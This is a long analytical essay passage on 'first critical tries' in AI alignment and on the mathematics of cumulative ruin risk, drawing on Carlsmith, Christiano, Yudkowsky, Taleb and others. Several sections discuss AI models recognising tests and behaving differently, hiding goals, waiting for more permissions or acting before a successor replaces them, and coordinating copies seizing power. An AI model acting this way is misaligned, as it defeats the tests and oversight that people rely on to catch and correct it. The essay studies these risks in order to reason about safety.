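Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that almost any action can count as a critical try. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water assumes it contains no deadly poison, and would not live to learn from being wrong. This doesn't worry anyone, because the assumption is almost certainly true.

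The important questions, then, are how likely the assumption is to be false and how much people can learn about it in safer settings. Carlsmith notes that the moon landing succeeded the first time because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous work. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that people won't be able to learn enough this way, which is a separate claim from saying that there will be a critical try.

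A critical try is also different from a deadline. One commenter on the 2026 essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If there is time for several missions to deflect it, one can fail and another can follow. But a shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody would know whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that being first is also a matter of degree. A first flight into orbit is very much a first try if no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the space station is hardly one, even if the astronauts are new.

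The same reasoning applies to artifacts. Opening an AI-made spreadsheet is a critical try because our assumption that it can't kill everyone must be right the first time. We have excellent reasons to believe that assumption, but much weaker reasons to assume that a newly designed organism will die out if it escapes.

Whether a try is critical also depends on how well the rest of the world could withstand a failure. Carlsmith recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over, so that one misaligned AI would not be fatal. He warns that this is harder to guarantee for groups of AIs, which might succeed by coordinating, or by seeking power at around the same time without coordinating. A trial with a few copies may not show what thousands of copies would do together. For example, testing a single agent could not have shown how OpenAI's agents worked together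 in July 2026.

### How much risk a trial can remove

Testing a dangerous mechanism requires a trial that can trigger it, and that trial may itself be the critical try. A commenter on *Irretrievability* illustrates this with the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If we think a bomb of a certain size might do this, testing one a tenth as powerful doesn't help. Working upwards in steps would help only if the smaller explosions gave some measurable sign of what the larger ones would do.

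We can calculate how much a trial helps. Let p be the probability that an artifact contains a fatal mechanism, which full deployment would certainly trigger. If the mechanism is there, the trial triggers it with probability t. If the trial does trigger it, people contain the damage and cancel the deployment with probability c. There are two ways for the disaster to happen:

- The trial misses the mechanism and full deployment triggers it, with probability p × (1 − t).
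- The trial triggers the mechanism and nobody contains it, with probability p × t × (1 − c).

Adding these gives

total risk = p × (1 − tc)

Suppose p is 2 percent. If the trial can't trigger the mechanism, t is zero and the total risk is still 2 percent. If the trial is certain to trigger it but nobody could contain the result, c is zero and the total risk is again 2 percent, because the disaster would just happen earlier, during the trial. To halve the risk, t × c must be at least 50 percent.

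For many faults this is easy. If the CrowdStrike update had gone to a small first stage, t and c would both have been close to 1 for its fault. For a trial of CFC refrigerators in one city, t would have been close to zero. A field trial of a gene drive has a high t and possibly a very low c.

Making a trial more realistic usually raises t and lowers c, but people can sometimes separate the mechanism from its consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute did this by giving GPT-6 Astra simulated targets to attack. Kokotajlo suggests raising t with realistic tests that an AI can't recognise as tests, and raising c with monitoring and layers of redundancy.

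People can also overestimate c, as American physicists did before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar mistake in 2026 by relying on isolation that failed. Containment has to keep working during the failure it is meant to contain, which Viking 1's software updates did not do.

### Artifacts that can tell a trial from full use

A vaccine is a passive artifact, which can't detect whether it is in a trial or in general use. A trial may still miss something, as CrowdStrike's tests missed the 21st field, but testers can address this with a larger or more varied trial. Engineers can also use stand-ins. In Kokotajlo's example, a dummy with the mass of a human body can take an astronaut's place on a test flight because the rocket will fly the same way.

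He then asks us to imagine a spacecraft whose software always detects whether it is on a test flight and uses that information in many other calculations. For some reason, nobody can read the code. A successful test would then be weak evidence that a flight with astronauts would go well. Kokotajlo thinks AI developers face a similar problem, because a capable AI may work out that it is being tested and choose to behave differently.

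Even an unintelligent program can behave differently in a test if its maker knows how the tests work. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI that writes programs could likewise make one behave differently under a condition that no trial will meet, such as a date two years away.

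Evaluation awareness is an AI's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one OpenAI training run. The same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of conversations in one set of automated tests.

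In 2025, another group, led by Joe Needham, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

These figures measure different things, so we can't combine them into a trend. The first two leave out any model that recognised a test without mentioning it. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result. All three come from 2025, and more capable models have since replaced the ones tested. The newer models are probably at least as good at recognising tests, unless developers have made the tests much more realistic.

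A staged rollout is better than a laboratory test at exposing a system that behaves well only in tests, because its first thousand users are real. But a system that waits for more users, wider permissions or a later year before misbehaving would still pass. And if the artifact turns out to be dangerous, it will be harder to contain because it is already outside the laboratory.

### Choosing among candidates by their trials

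An AI can write a hundred versions of a program as easily as one, and a company can try them all and keep the best. This makes hidden faults a bigger problem.

Suppose a company tries 100 trading programs 1,000 times each. Of these, 99 earn $900 per use and never lose much. The other earns $1,000 per use but loses $1 billion once in every 10,000 uses on average. This dangerous program has a 90 percent chance of getting through its trial without the loss, in which case it will have earned more than any other. A company that picks the program with the highest earnings therefore has a 90 percent chance of picking the dangerous one, compared with 1 percent if it picked at random.

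The dangerous program wins because it earns a little more by taking a risk that the trial is too short to reveal. Similarly, a shorter program might win a speed test because it leaves out a safety check that isn't needed during the test.

Hidden faults can also be a problem when the company only checks whether a program passes. Suppose that of every 1,000 programs an AI writes, 989 fail the trial, ten pass but have a hidden fault, and one is sound. A program that passes then has a 91 percent chance of having a hidden fault. If the company tries only one program, it will probably have nothing to deploy, and it has only a 1 percent chance of deploying one with a hidden fault. If it keeps trying programs until one passes, up to a limit of 100, that chance rises to 61 percent. With a limit of 1,000, it is 91 percent.

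A program that passes the trial is still much more likely to be sound than one picked at random, but the trial removes only the faults it can detect. The same is true when a company repairs a single program until it passes. For example, a test suite with over a million checks missed the 19 regressions in Bun. If developers train an AI whenever they catch it misbehaving, the training may make it behave better or make its misbehaviour harder to catch, and they will see fewer failures in both cases.

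A second trial that isn't used to make the choice can help if it is a different kind of test from the first. In the trading example, someone could check what each program would do in a market crash. Another 1,000 ordinary uses would have the same 90 percent chance of missing the fault as the first 1,000.

### The case for learning as we go

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot beforehand. He says Yudkowsky often conflates needing to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn much before it. Researchers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures and improve their methods by trial and error. Christiano worries more that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to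 solve it in time.

Christiano also answers the argument about deception, arguing that researchers can study deceptive AIs in advance. If they fail to solve deception, they die of that and the later problems don't matter, and if they solve it, they can go on to study those problems. This seems right but incomplete, because people also need to know whether they have solved deception, and an AI that hides its goals well may look exactly like one that isn't hiding any.

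Christiano expects the move from safe training to dangerous tasks to be more gradual than a huge leap. He thinks early systems will probably carry out large projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks that gave quick feedback, and that developers will keep training their systems as these become more capable. Because training rewards impressive results, he also expects it to weed out any AI that conceals its abilities while it waits for an opportunity. This is a better reason to expect that AIs won't hide their abilities than that they won't hide their goals, since an AI could do impressive work and still have goals its makers would not like.

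Yudkowsky's general answer in *Irretrievability*, which doesn't address Christiano's points one by one, is that people can learn from experience and still not learn enough. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without that knowledge, but it still failed. Yudkowsky adds that experience can mislead, as when French generals drew confident but wrong lessons from the First World War.

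Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, objected in 2025 to the idea of a sharp line between safe and dangerous AI. He expects capabilities to grow continuously and AIs to take on more responsible work in stages. If they are misaligned, he thinks people will see larger and larger failures well before one that kills everyone, because an AI that still makes mistakes at everything else is unlikely to hide its goals perfectly. He still thinks things could go badly, since people could have many chances to fix the problem and waste them all.

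If a misaligned AI has a one in 1,000 chance of giving itself away in each use, the chance that it gets through 10,000 independent uses undetected is about one in 22,000. But copies of one model in similar situations don't behave independently, and an AI that is waiting to act has little to hide until it does.

In a March 2025 statement on its approach to safety, OpenAI made a similar case for what it calls iterative deployment. It had once treated the arrival of human-level AI as a single moment to prepare for, and in 2019 it initially withheld its model GPT-2 out of caution. It now saw that arrival as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

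Yudkowsky replies that a gradual process can still fail all at once. Mars Observer travelled to Mars continuously, and NASA lost it anyway. However small the steps are, at some point an AI becomes able to kill everyone, and nobody can test it after that without risking that it will. He gives the same answer to people who hope that several AIs will keep one another in check. That plan might work, but if it fails there will be no chance to try another.

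His own example of the borrowed money suggests that small steps do help against some thieves. A lender who raises the loan from $10 to $100, then $1,000 and so on, will catch anyone who would steal a moderate sum, but not a thief patient enough to wait for the billion. But developers often replace their models, which gives a misaligned AI a reason to act early, before a successor with different goals takes its place. If its successors will share its goals, it can still wait.

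The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. As Barak expected, AI agents failed in a way that people could see and survive. But the earlier warning signs hadn't prevented the attack, so a visible failure doesn't guarantee that anybody learns from it in time.

### How much transfers

The 2026 discussion clarified what the two sides disagree about. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that both sides accept that there will be a critical try and that people can learn something from experiments beforehand. They differ over how much of what people learn from safe systems still holds for dangerous ones, and he thought nothing in Yudkowsky's essay could settle that. He also found it unclear which event should count as the critical try. It could be when people hand safety research over to AIs, when AIs could first take over by conspiring, or when the AIs given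 that research build a superintelligence.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, set out a similar view in more detail. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance. This work includes alignment research, making society harder to attack, and getting weaker AIs to help with the research. How much the work helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects this process to repeat a limited number of times, ending either in catastrophe or in a handover to AIs that can manage the situation from then on.

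Yudkowsky expects too little to transfer because of what happened to Mars Observer. The change from a test chamber on Earth to space was enough to destroy it, though NASA understood both environments well. He argues that the change from today's AIs to a superintelligence must be far larger, that people understand AIs far less well, and that it is absurd to claim otherwise. The comparison is a good reason for caution, but Greenblatt and Marks seem right that it doesn't yield a number. A large change may not affect the relevant behaviour, and a small one, such as a specific value in the 21st field, may cause a disaster.

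Kokotajlo, who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky, puts much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI. It could reveal a dangerous AI before it acts, which would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another commenter replied that the company would carry on anyway, because a competitor would otherwise catch up. In the formula above, c includes both detecting the danger and stopping in response.

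### Evidence that would measure transfer

For ordinary artifacts, companies could use their own records to measure how well lessons from a trial transfer to wider deployment. Before each expansion, they would write down which kinds of failure they expect and how often. Afterwards, they would calculate what share of the serious failures were of kinds the trial had revealed. If that share fell as the AI systems writing the programs became more capable, that would support Yudkowsky's view; if it stayed high over many releases, that would support Barak's.

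Researchers can also estimate t directly by planting a fault and seeing whether a trial finds it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not. People running an ordinary trial usually have the same limited access. Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

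To find out whether evaluation awareness matters, developers could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar tasks from real users. A model that behaves worse with real users may be responding to the difference between the two settings. This comparison works only for faults that show up in ordinary use, because a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises would behave well in both.

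The closest substitute for the last step is a series of smaller ones. Researchers could develop a safeguard on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next and record how often it fails. Repeating this over several generations would show whether larger jumps in capability cause more failures. Applying the result to an AI that could kill everyone would still be an extrapolation, because none of the tested models had that option.

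In an exchange with Christiano on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky was already nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreements before the "mission-critical stage". Christiano claimed in 2022 that Yudkowsky would have lost many predictions to people with views like Christiano's if he had been making concrete ones for the previous ten years. Other people could check such claims if both sides wrote down, before each new generation of models, which safeguards they expected to fail.

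## How does the risk of ruin build up over many deployments?

A company that survives one risky deployment will usually make another. Each risk may look acceptable by itself, but the series can still end in ruin, because ruin is permanent. The simplest example is a gambler who starts with $10, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and stops at either $1,000 or nothing. The gambler has a 1 percent chance of reaching $1,000. Because the game is fair, the gambler's average holding stays at $10, and since every game ends at $1,000 or nothing, 1 percent of games must end at $1,000. A higher target has a lower chance, and a gambler who never chooses to stop will certainly go broke, a result mathematicians call the gambler's ruin.

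A slightly favourable coin can greatly reduce the chance of ruin. If the gambler wins 51 percent of $1 bets, the chance of ever falling $1 below the starting amount is 49/51, or about 96 percent. A gambler who starts with $10 is ruined only after falling by a further dollar ten times, so the chance of ruin is (49/51)^10, or 67 percent. For a gambler who starts with $100, it is 1.8 percent. The gambler's money tends to grow while the bets stay at $1, so each bet becomes less dangerous.

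### Adding up small risks

Deploying an artifact that could ruin its users in a single use is more like betting everything each time, because past gains offer no protection. If each deployment has a probability p of causing ruin, independently of the others, the chance of ruin over n deployments is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Deployments | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
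| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10% |

*The Precautionary Principle* also uses a risk of one in 10,000 as its example, and concludes that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. How soon ruin becomes likely depends on how often people take the risk. At one deployment a year, the chance of ruin reaches 50 percent after about 6,900 years, but if an AI system writes 100 such programs a day and people deploy them all, it reaches 50 percent after about 69 days.

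These totals can also mislead. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations of the value of reducing such risks often use cumulative risk when they should use the risk in each period. Cutting the total over 10,000 deployments from 63 percent to 1 percent requires making every one of those deployments about 100 times safer. Making only the next one perfectly safe would hardly change the total.

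The risk doesn't add up in this way if the deployments share a hidden fault. Suppose a program has a one in 10,000 chance of being fatal the first time anybody uses it, and otherwise is never fatal. One clean deployment then rules out the fault, so the total risk stays at one in 10,000 however many deployments follow.

### When the total stays below 1

Ruin is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough from one deployment to the next. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chance of ruin at each deployment, given survival up to then, and suppose none is 1. The chance of surviving forever is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The chance of ever being ruined is at most that sum.

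The table shows four patterns that all start at one in 10,000.

| Risk at deployment k | Total after a million deployments | Total if deployments never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Divided by k | 0.14% | 100% |
| Divided by k² | 0.016% | 0.016% |
| Halved each time | 0.02% | 0.02% |

In the second row, ruin is certain eventually, but that matters little to someone planning a million deployments. For any realistic number of deployments, the size of the sum over those deployments matters more than whether the infinite sum is finite.

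The actual risk has to fall, and our estimate of it can fall even when the risk doesn't. By the rule of succession, someone who has seen k clean deployments will estimate the next one's chance of failure as 1/(k + 2). That estimate falls after every success, but the sum of these estimates grows without limit, so that person should still expect a failure eventually. To lower the risk itself, people have to change something, such as the artifacts, the safeguards or the amount they could lose.

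### The insurer's ruin

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced a model of an insurer's ruin in 1903, and Harald Cramér developed it in the 1930s. An insurer starts with reserves u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, with an average size of μ, so

reserves after t years = u + ct − all claims so far

Ruin happens when the reserves fall below zero. It is certain if the premiums don't exceed the average claims, λμ. If the premiums are higher, the insurer may survive forever, and its chance of ruin depends on its reserves and on the tail of the claims. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the two classical results.

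If the claims have a light tail, such as an exponential one, the chance of ruin is close to k × e^(−Ru) for large reserves u, where k and R depend on the claims and the premiums. Every extra dollar of reserves cuts the risk by the same proportion, as it did for the gambler with the favourable coin.

Heavy-tailed claims give a different formula, which we can get with a rough argument:

1. After t years, the reserves have grown to about u + (c − λμ)t.
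2. In each year, the chance that a single claim exceeds the reserves is about λ times the probability that one claim is that large.
3. Adding this up over all future years gives

chance of ruin ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ P(claim > z) dz, from z = u to infinity

For a power law with a tail index α above 1, the integral is proportional to u^−(α − 1). Doubling the reserves therefore divides the risk of ruin by only about 1.4 when α is 1.5, and by about 1.07 when α is 1.1.

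Suppose the average claim is $1 million and premiums are 20 percent higher than average claims. With an exponential tail, the insurer needs about $27 million in reserves to keep the chance of ruin at 1 percent, and another $14 million to bring it down to 0.1 percent. With a power-law tail and an α of 1.5, it needs about $37 billion for 1 percent and $3.7 trillion for 0.1 percent. If α is 1 or less, the average claim is infinite, and ruin is certain whatever the insurer charges. Several measured values of α for cyber losses are in that range, so an insurer that covers such losses depends on policy limits.

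The argument above works because of what *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) calls "the principle of a single big jump". With light tails, ruin usually follows a long run of claims that are more frequent or somewhat larger than normal, so the insurer can see its reserves shrinking and raise prices. With heavy tails, the reserves usually look normal until one enormous claim arrives, so a stopping rule based on mounting losses would probably not trigger in time.

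Being allowed to continue after a ruinous loss also helps less when losses are heavy-tailed. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model driven by a compound mixed* (2026) considers an insurer that can sometimes keep operating with negative reserves. If its claims are heavy-tailed and its initial reserves are large, this makes almost no difference to its chance of ruin, because the claim that takes its reserves below zero will probably take them far below.

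The same analysis covers an insurer that doesn't know how often claims will arrive. Suppose average claims are equally likely to be 70 or 95 percent of premiums. The risk of ruin is then more than twice what the insurer would calculate from the midpoint, 82.5 percent, because the bad case leaves a margin of only 5 percent of premiums. As reserves grow, the risk still falls at the same slow rate.

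### What counts as reserves for a society

A society's reserves are whatever lets it absorb a loss and continue, such as stored food, spare hospital beds, and people who know how to rebuild. Reserves have to match the kind of loss, so money doesn't help much if an epidemic has killed the nurses.

Societies can increase these reserves, and the benefits of new technology help them do so. But if the losses have a heavy tail, doubling the reserves may reduce the risk only slightly. Limiting the largest possible loss can reduce it much more. In the insurer's model, any fixed limit on claims makes the exponential formula apply again, though the reserves still have to be large compared with the limit.

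A bankrupt company's staff can find other jobs, and a country can get help from its neighbours after an earthquake. *The Precautionary Principle* points out that a ruined gambler may be able to earn more money elsewhere, but that global ruin leaves nobody outside to help.

### What survivors can learn from a clean record

Anyone who looks back over a series of deployments has, by definition, survived them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped them out. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Among histories in which people survive, the share with an eruption is

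(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The survivors would see eruptions in about 9 percent of periods, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as survival becomes less likely. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

Ćirković and colleagues applied this to a safety argument for particle colliders. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with far more energy than any collider could produce, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this should not reassure us, because if the Earth and the Moon had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

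Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. Surviving for a long time is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × q^k

The last factor doesn't contain P, so it doesn't change the relative likelihood of different values of P given the history. The survivors can estimate P as they would estimate the bias of a coin. For example, one eruption in 11 periods is 72 times as likely if P is 1/11 as if P is 1/2, whether eruptions are deadly or harmless. The figure of 5.5 is correct for a different question, which is how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know P.

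Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. The Martian and an Earthling know the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk. The absence of a fatal eruption is equally strong evidence for both, even though the Earthling couldn't have observed one.

Thomas expects one step to be controversial, because the number of people who ever live depends on whether there is a fatal eruption, and philosophers disagree about whether that should affect how someone reasons about chances. Thomas thinks we shouldn't have to settle that disagreement before reasoning about coins in the ordinary way, which seems right. Otherwise we couldn't estimate the bias of any coin whose result affected how many people were born.

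If Thomas is right, the cosmic-ray record is good evidence after all. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated how often the vacuum of space might collapse into a different state, which would destroy every planet it reached. To avoid the supposed bias, they used the formation dates of planets, and found with 95 percent confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years just from the fact that none has reached us in 13.7 billion years, which is the rule of three again.

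None of this makes a short record informative, and a new organism has no billion-year history of natural trials.

Survivorship bias also arises when someone collects records only from survivors. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a program 1,000 times, and each use has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the company. About 368 companies survive. A researcher who surveys only those companies will count 368,000 uses without a disaster and put the risk below one in 120,000, which is more than 100 times too low. The researcher also needs to count the 632 ruined companies. A single company that used only its own 1,000 disaster-free uses would get an upper limit of 0.3 percent, which is consistent with the true risk of 0.1 percent.

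### One bettor over time and many bettors at once

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists make a related mistake when they judge a gamble by its average result. His standard example is a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. Average wealth across players grows by 5 percent per round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so in the long run each player loses about 5 percent per round. If many players each start with $100, after 100 rounds the median player has 52 cents, while a few very lucky players raise the average to about $13,000.

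A process is ergodic if the average over time for one participant equals the average over many participants at one moment. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue that averages over many parallel outcomes matter little to someone who experiences only one of them. They propose judging a gamble by the growth rate of wealth over time. When gains and losses multiply, this means averaging the logarithm of wealth. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) used the same idea to explain why learning from past data may fail to predict future behaviour.

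Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that Peters has misunderstood the standard theory. In expected utility theory, a person gives each outcome a subjective value and weights that value by the outcome's probability. This works for a choice made only once, and it doesn't assume that the person will experience the average or that the process is ergodic. The theory can also explain why someone would refuse Peters's coin toss, since anyone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* similarly describes Peters's programme as an old method of maximising growth with a new justification.

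Doctor and colleagues also show that choosing by growth rate can lead to absurd decisions. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, so they are certain to end with less than a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 every round, except for a one in 10,000 chance each time of wiping out practically everything, so more than 99.9 percent of the time they end with $10 million. Almost everyone would choose the second, but the first has the higher average growth rate because the rare loss in the second is so extreme.

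This objection to using the growth rate for three rounds is convincing, but Peters's point has more force when the series is long. Someone who plays the second process for three rounds instead of keeping the $10,000 faces a 0.03 percent chance of ruin. Over 10,000 rounds that chance is 63 percent, and a single bad round would outweigh all the gains from the others. If a thousand companies each take such a risk once, nearly all of them will do well, but a company that takes it every day for decades probably won't.

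## When is a single deployment too risky to make even once?

A company that plans one risky trial can compare the average gain with the average loss. Let p be the probability that the trial causes a catastrophe and L the loss if it does. Let B be the average direct benefit of the trial, and V the average value of what it teaches. The trial is worth running if

B + V > p × L

so the highest acceptable probability, known as the break-even probability, is (B + V)/L.

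V depends on whether the trial could change anyone's plans. Suppose a company will abandon a new organism unless it can run a trial, and there is a 20 percent chance that the trial would lead the company to go ahead and gain $5 billion. V is then $1 billion. V is zero if the company would do the same thing whatever the trial revealed, and a catastrophe adds nothing to V if it leaves nobody to use what was learned.

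### Why trials can't show that the risk is low enough

Suppose the worst outcome of a trial is the death of all 8 billion people, and we value each life at $10 million, which is roughly what US agencies use when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. L is then $8 × 10^16. If B + V is $1 billion, the break-even probability is

10^9 / (8 × 10^16) = 1.25 × 10^−8

or one in 80 million. By the rule of three, showing that p is below this takes about 240 million clean trials. But if p is exactly at break-even, the chance that at least one of those trials causes the catastrophe is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent.

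Changing B, V or L changes the number of trials but not the 95 percent. The rule of three requires enough trials that at least one failure, which here would kill everyone, would be almost certain if the failure rate were at the limit.

By the same calculation, testing is acceptable when people can absorb the losses. If a company earns $10,000 per trial and can lose $1 million at worst, it breaks even at a failure rate of 1 percent, and showing that the rate is lower takes 300 trials without a failure. If the rate is 1 percent, 300 trials will on average produce three failures, which lose the company the same $3 million that the trials earn, so the testing costs it nothing on average.

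If an artifact is either fatal on its first use or never fatal, one clean trial is enough to show that it is safe, but that trial carries all of the risk. So evidence that the probability of a fatal outcome is low enough must come from something other than trials of the artifact itself.

That evidence has to be very reliable, because the decision depends on the average of the possible values of p, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a reviewer is 99 percent sure that the risk is one in a trillion, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is one in 100,000. The average is about one in 10 million, which is eight times the break-even probability, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

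L is uncertain too. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, which would raise the break-even probability to one in 600,000. Also counting the people who would have lived in future centuries would make that probability much lower.

### Treating ruin as an infinite loss

In *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Taleb and his co-authors reject weighing expected losses against benefits when ruin is possible. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite, so any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite too, and no finite benefit could outweigh it.

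Taleb and his co-authors want to apply their precautionary principle only in extreme cases. The harm must be able to spread through a whole system, such as the global food supply, and it must be irreversible and total, like the extinction of humanity. If scientists aren't nearly certain that an action is free of this risk, the people proposing it have to prove that it is. For everything else, Taleb and his co-authors accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

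On these criteria, small amounts of nuclear power don't fall under the principle, because an accident does most of its damage locally and people have studied the risks for a long time. Vaccines don't either, and neither does crossing the road, since one pedestrian's death doesn't cause anyone else's. Genetically modified crops do fall under it, according to Taleb and his co-authors, because they can breed with wild plants and because so many people eat them. In 2014, almost 90 percent of the corn grown in the United States was genetically modified.

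The case against genetically modified crops seems weaker than the case against gene drives. Maize rarely survives without a farmer, so it can't spread far by itself. Modified corn reached so many people because farmers chose to plant it widely, and they could have expanded more slowly while others watched for harm. Taleb and his co-authors would answer that some harms take too long to appear, which is a fair concern but applies to any food.

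Treating ruin as infinitely bad would also rule out almost every action, because almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to ruin. Taleb and his co-authors reply that some risks are practically zero. For example, nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life on Earth, because life has survived trillions of small disturbances over 3 billion years. That is a good answer, but it depends on judging that the probability is low enough, and an infinite loss was supposed to make the size of the probability irrelevant.

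Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare two options that could both lead to ruin, since both have an infinite expected loss. A very large but finite loss L avoids this problem while keeping what seems right about the principle. As L grows, ordinary benefits matter less, until the choice depends almost entirely on which option has the lower probability of ruin.

### Risks on both sides

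Refusing a trial can be dangerous too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution offers no guidance when there are risks on both sides. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of research on new pathogens, which might help stop the next pandemic or cause it. Similarly, AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

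We can include this in the break-even rule. Let r be the amount by which the trial reduces the probability of some other catastrophe of the same size. The trial is then worth running if

B + V > (p − r) × L

If p is one in a million and r is two in a million, the trial makes everyone safer and should go ahead under the rule. But r is as hard to estimate as p, and people who want to run the trial have a reason to exaggerate r.

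Taleb and his co-authors consider one version of this argument deceitful, namely that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine. They compare it to telling poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They argue that hunger comes mostly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that the United States could feed far more people by burning less corn as fuel. Their reply therefore depends on there being a safer way to get the same benefit. Where there is one, r should count only what the trial would add to it.

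The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against refusing trials. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he denied in a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought that people who demand proof of safety before every trial can't try anything new, so they keep the old dangers and never learn to cope with surprises. Rotavirus vaccines are a good example, because rotavirus was far more dangerous than the vaccines' side effects.

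People can't learn from an error that kills them. Wildavsky made some allowance for this. According to the publisher's description of his book *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that learning from errors and recovering from them is usually better. So his argument is strong for most artifacts but weak for those that could cause ruin.

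### When nobody knows the probability

The break-even rule requires a value for p, and for a new kind of artifact there may be no data from which to estimate it. Some writers call this deep uncertainty and think it rules out cost-benefit analysis. One alternative is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Phillips-Robins disagrees, because people have to make decisions anyway and each decision implies something about the probabilities. A New Yorker who takes the subway to work is treating the chance of a terrorist attack that day as very small, even if they refuse to put a number on it. A regulator who allows or forbids a trial is also making an implicit judgment about the probabilities.

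Maximin can also lead to bad decisions. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001 percent chance that the trials have missed a serious long-term danger. Maximin requires rejecting the drug. But even if the hidden danger would harm 10 million people, the expected number harmed is only 100. This example doesn't count against Taleb's principle, because the harm would be limited to the people who take the drug.

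For other decisions, maximin gives no answer. Phillips-Robins points out that no policy can rule out a catastrophic pandemic, so every policy has the same worst case. If we apply precaution only to risks above some threshold, we need to estimate probabilities to identify them, and we could use the same estimates in a cost-benefit analysis.

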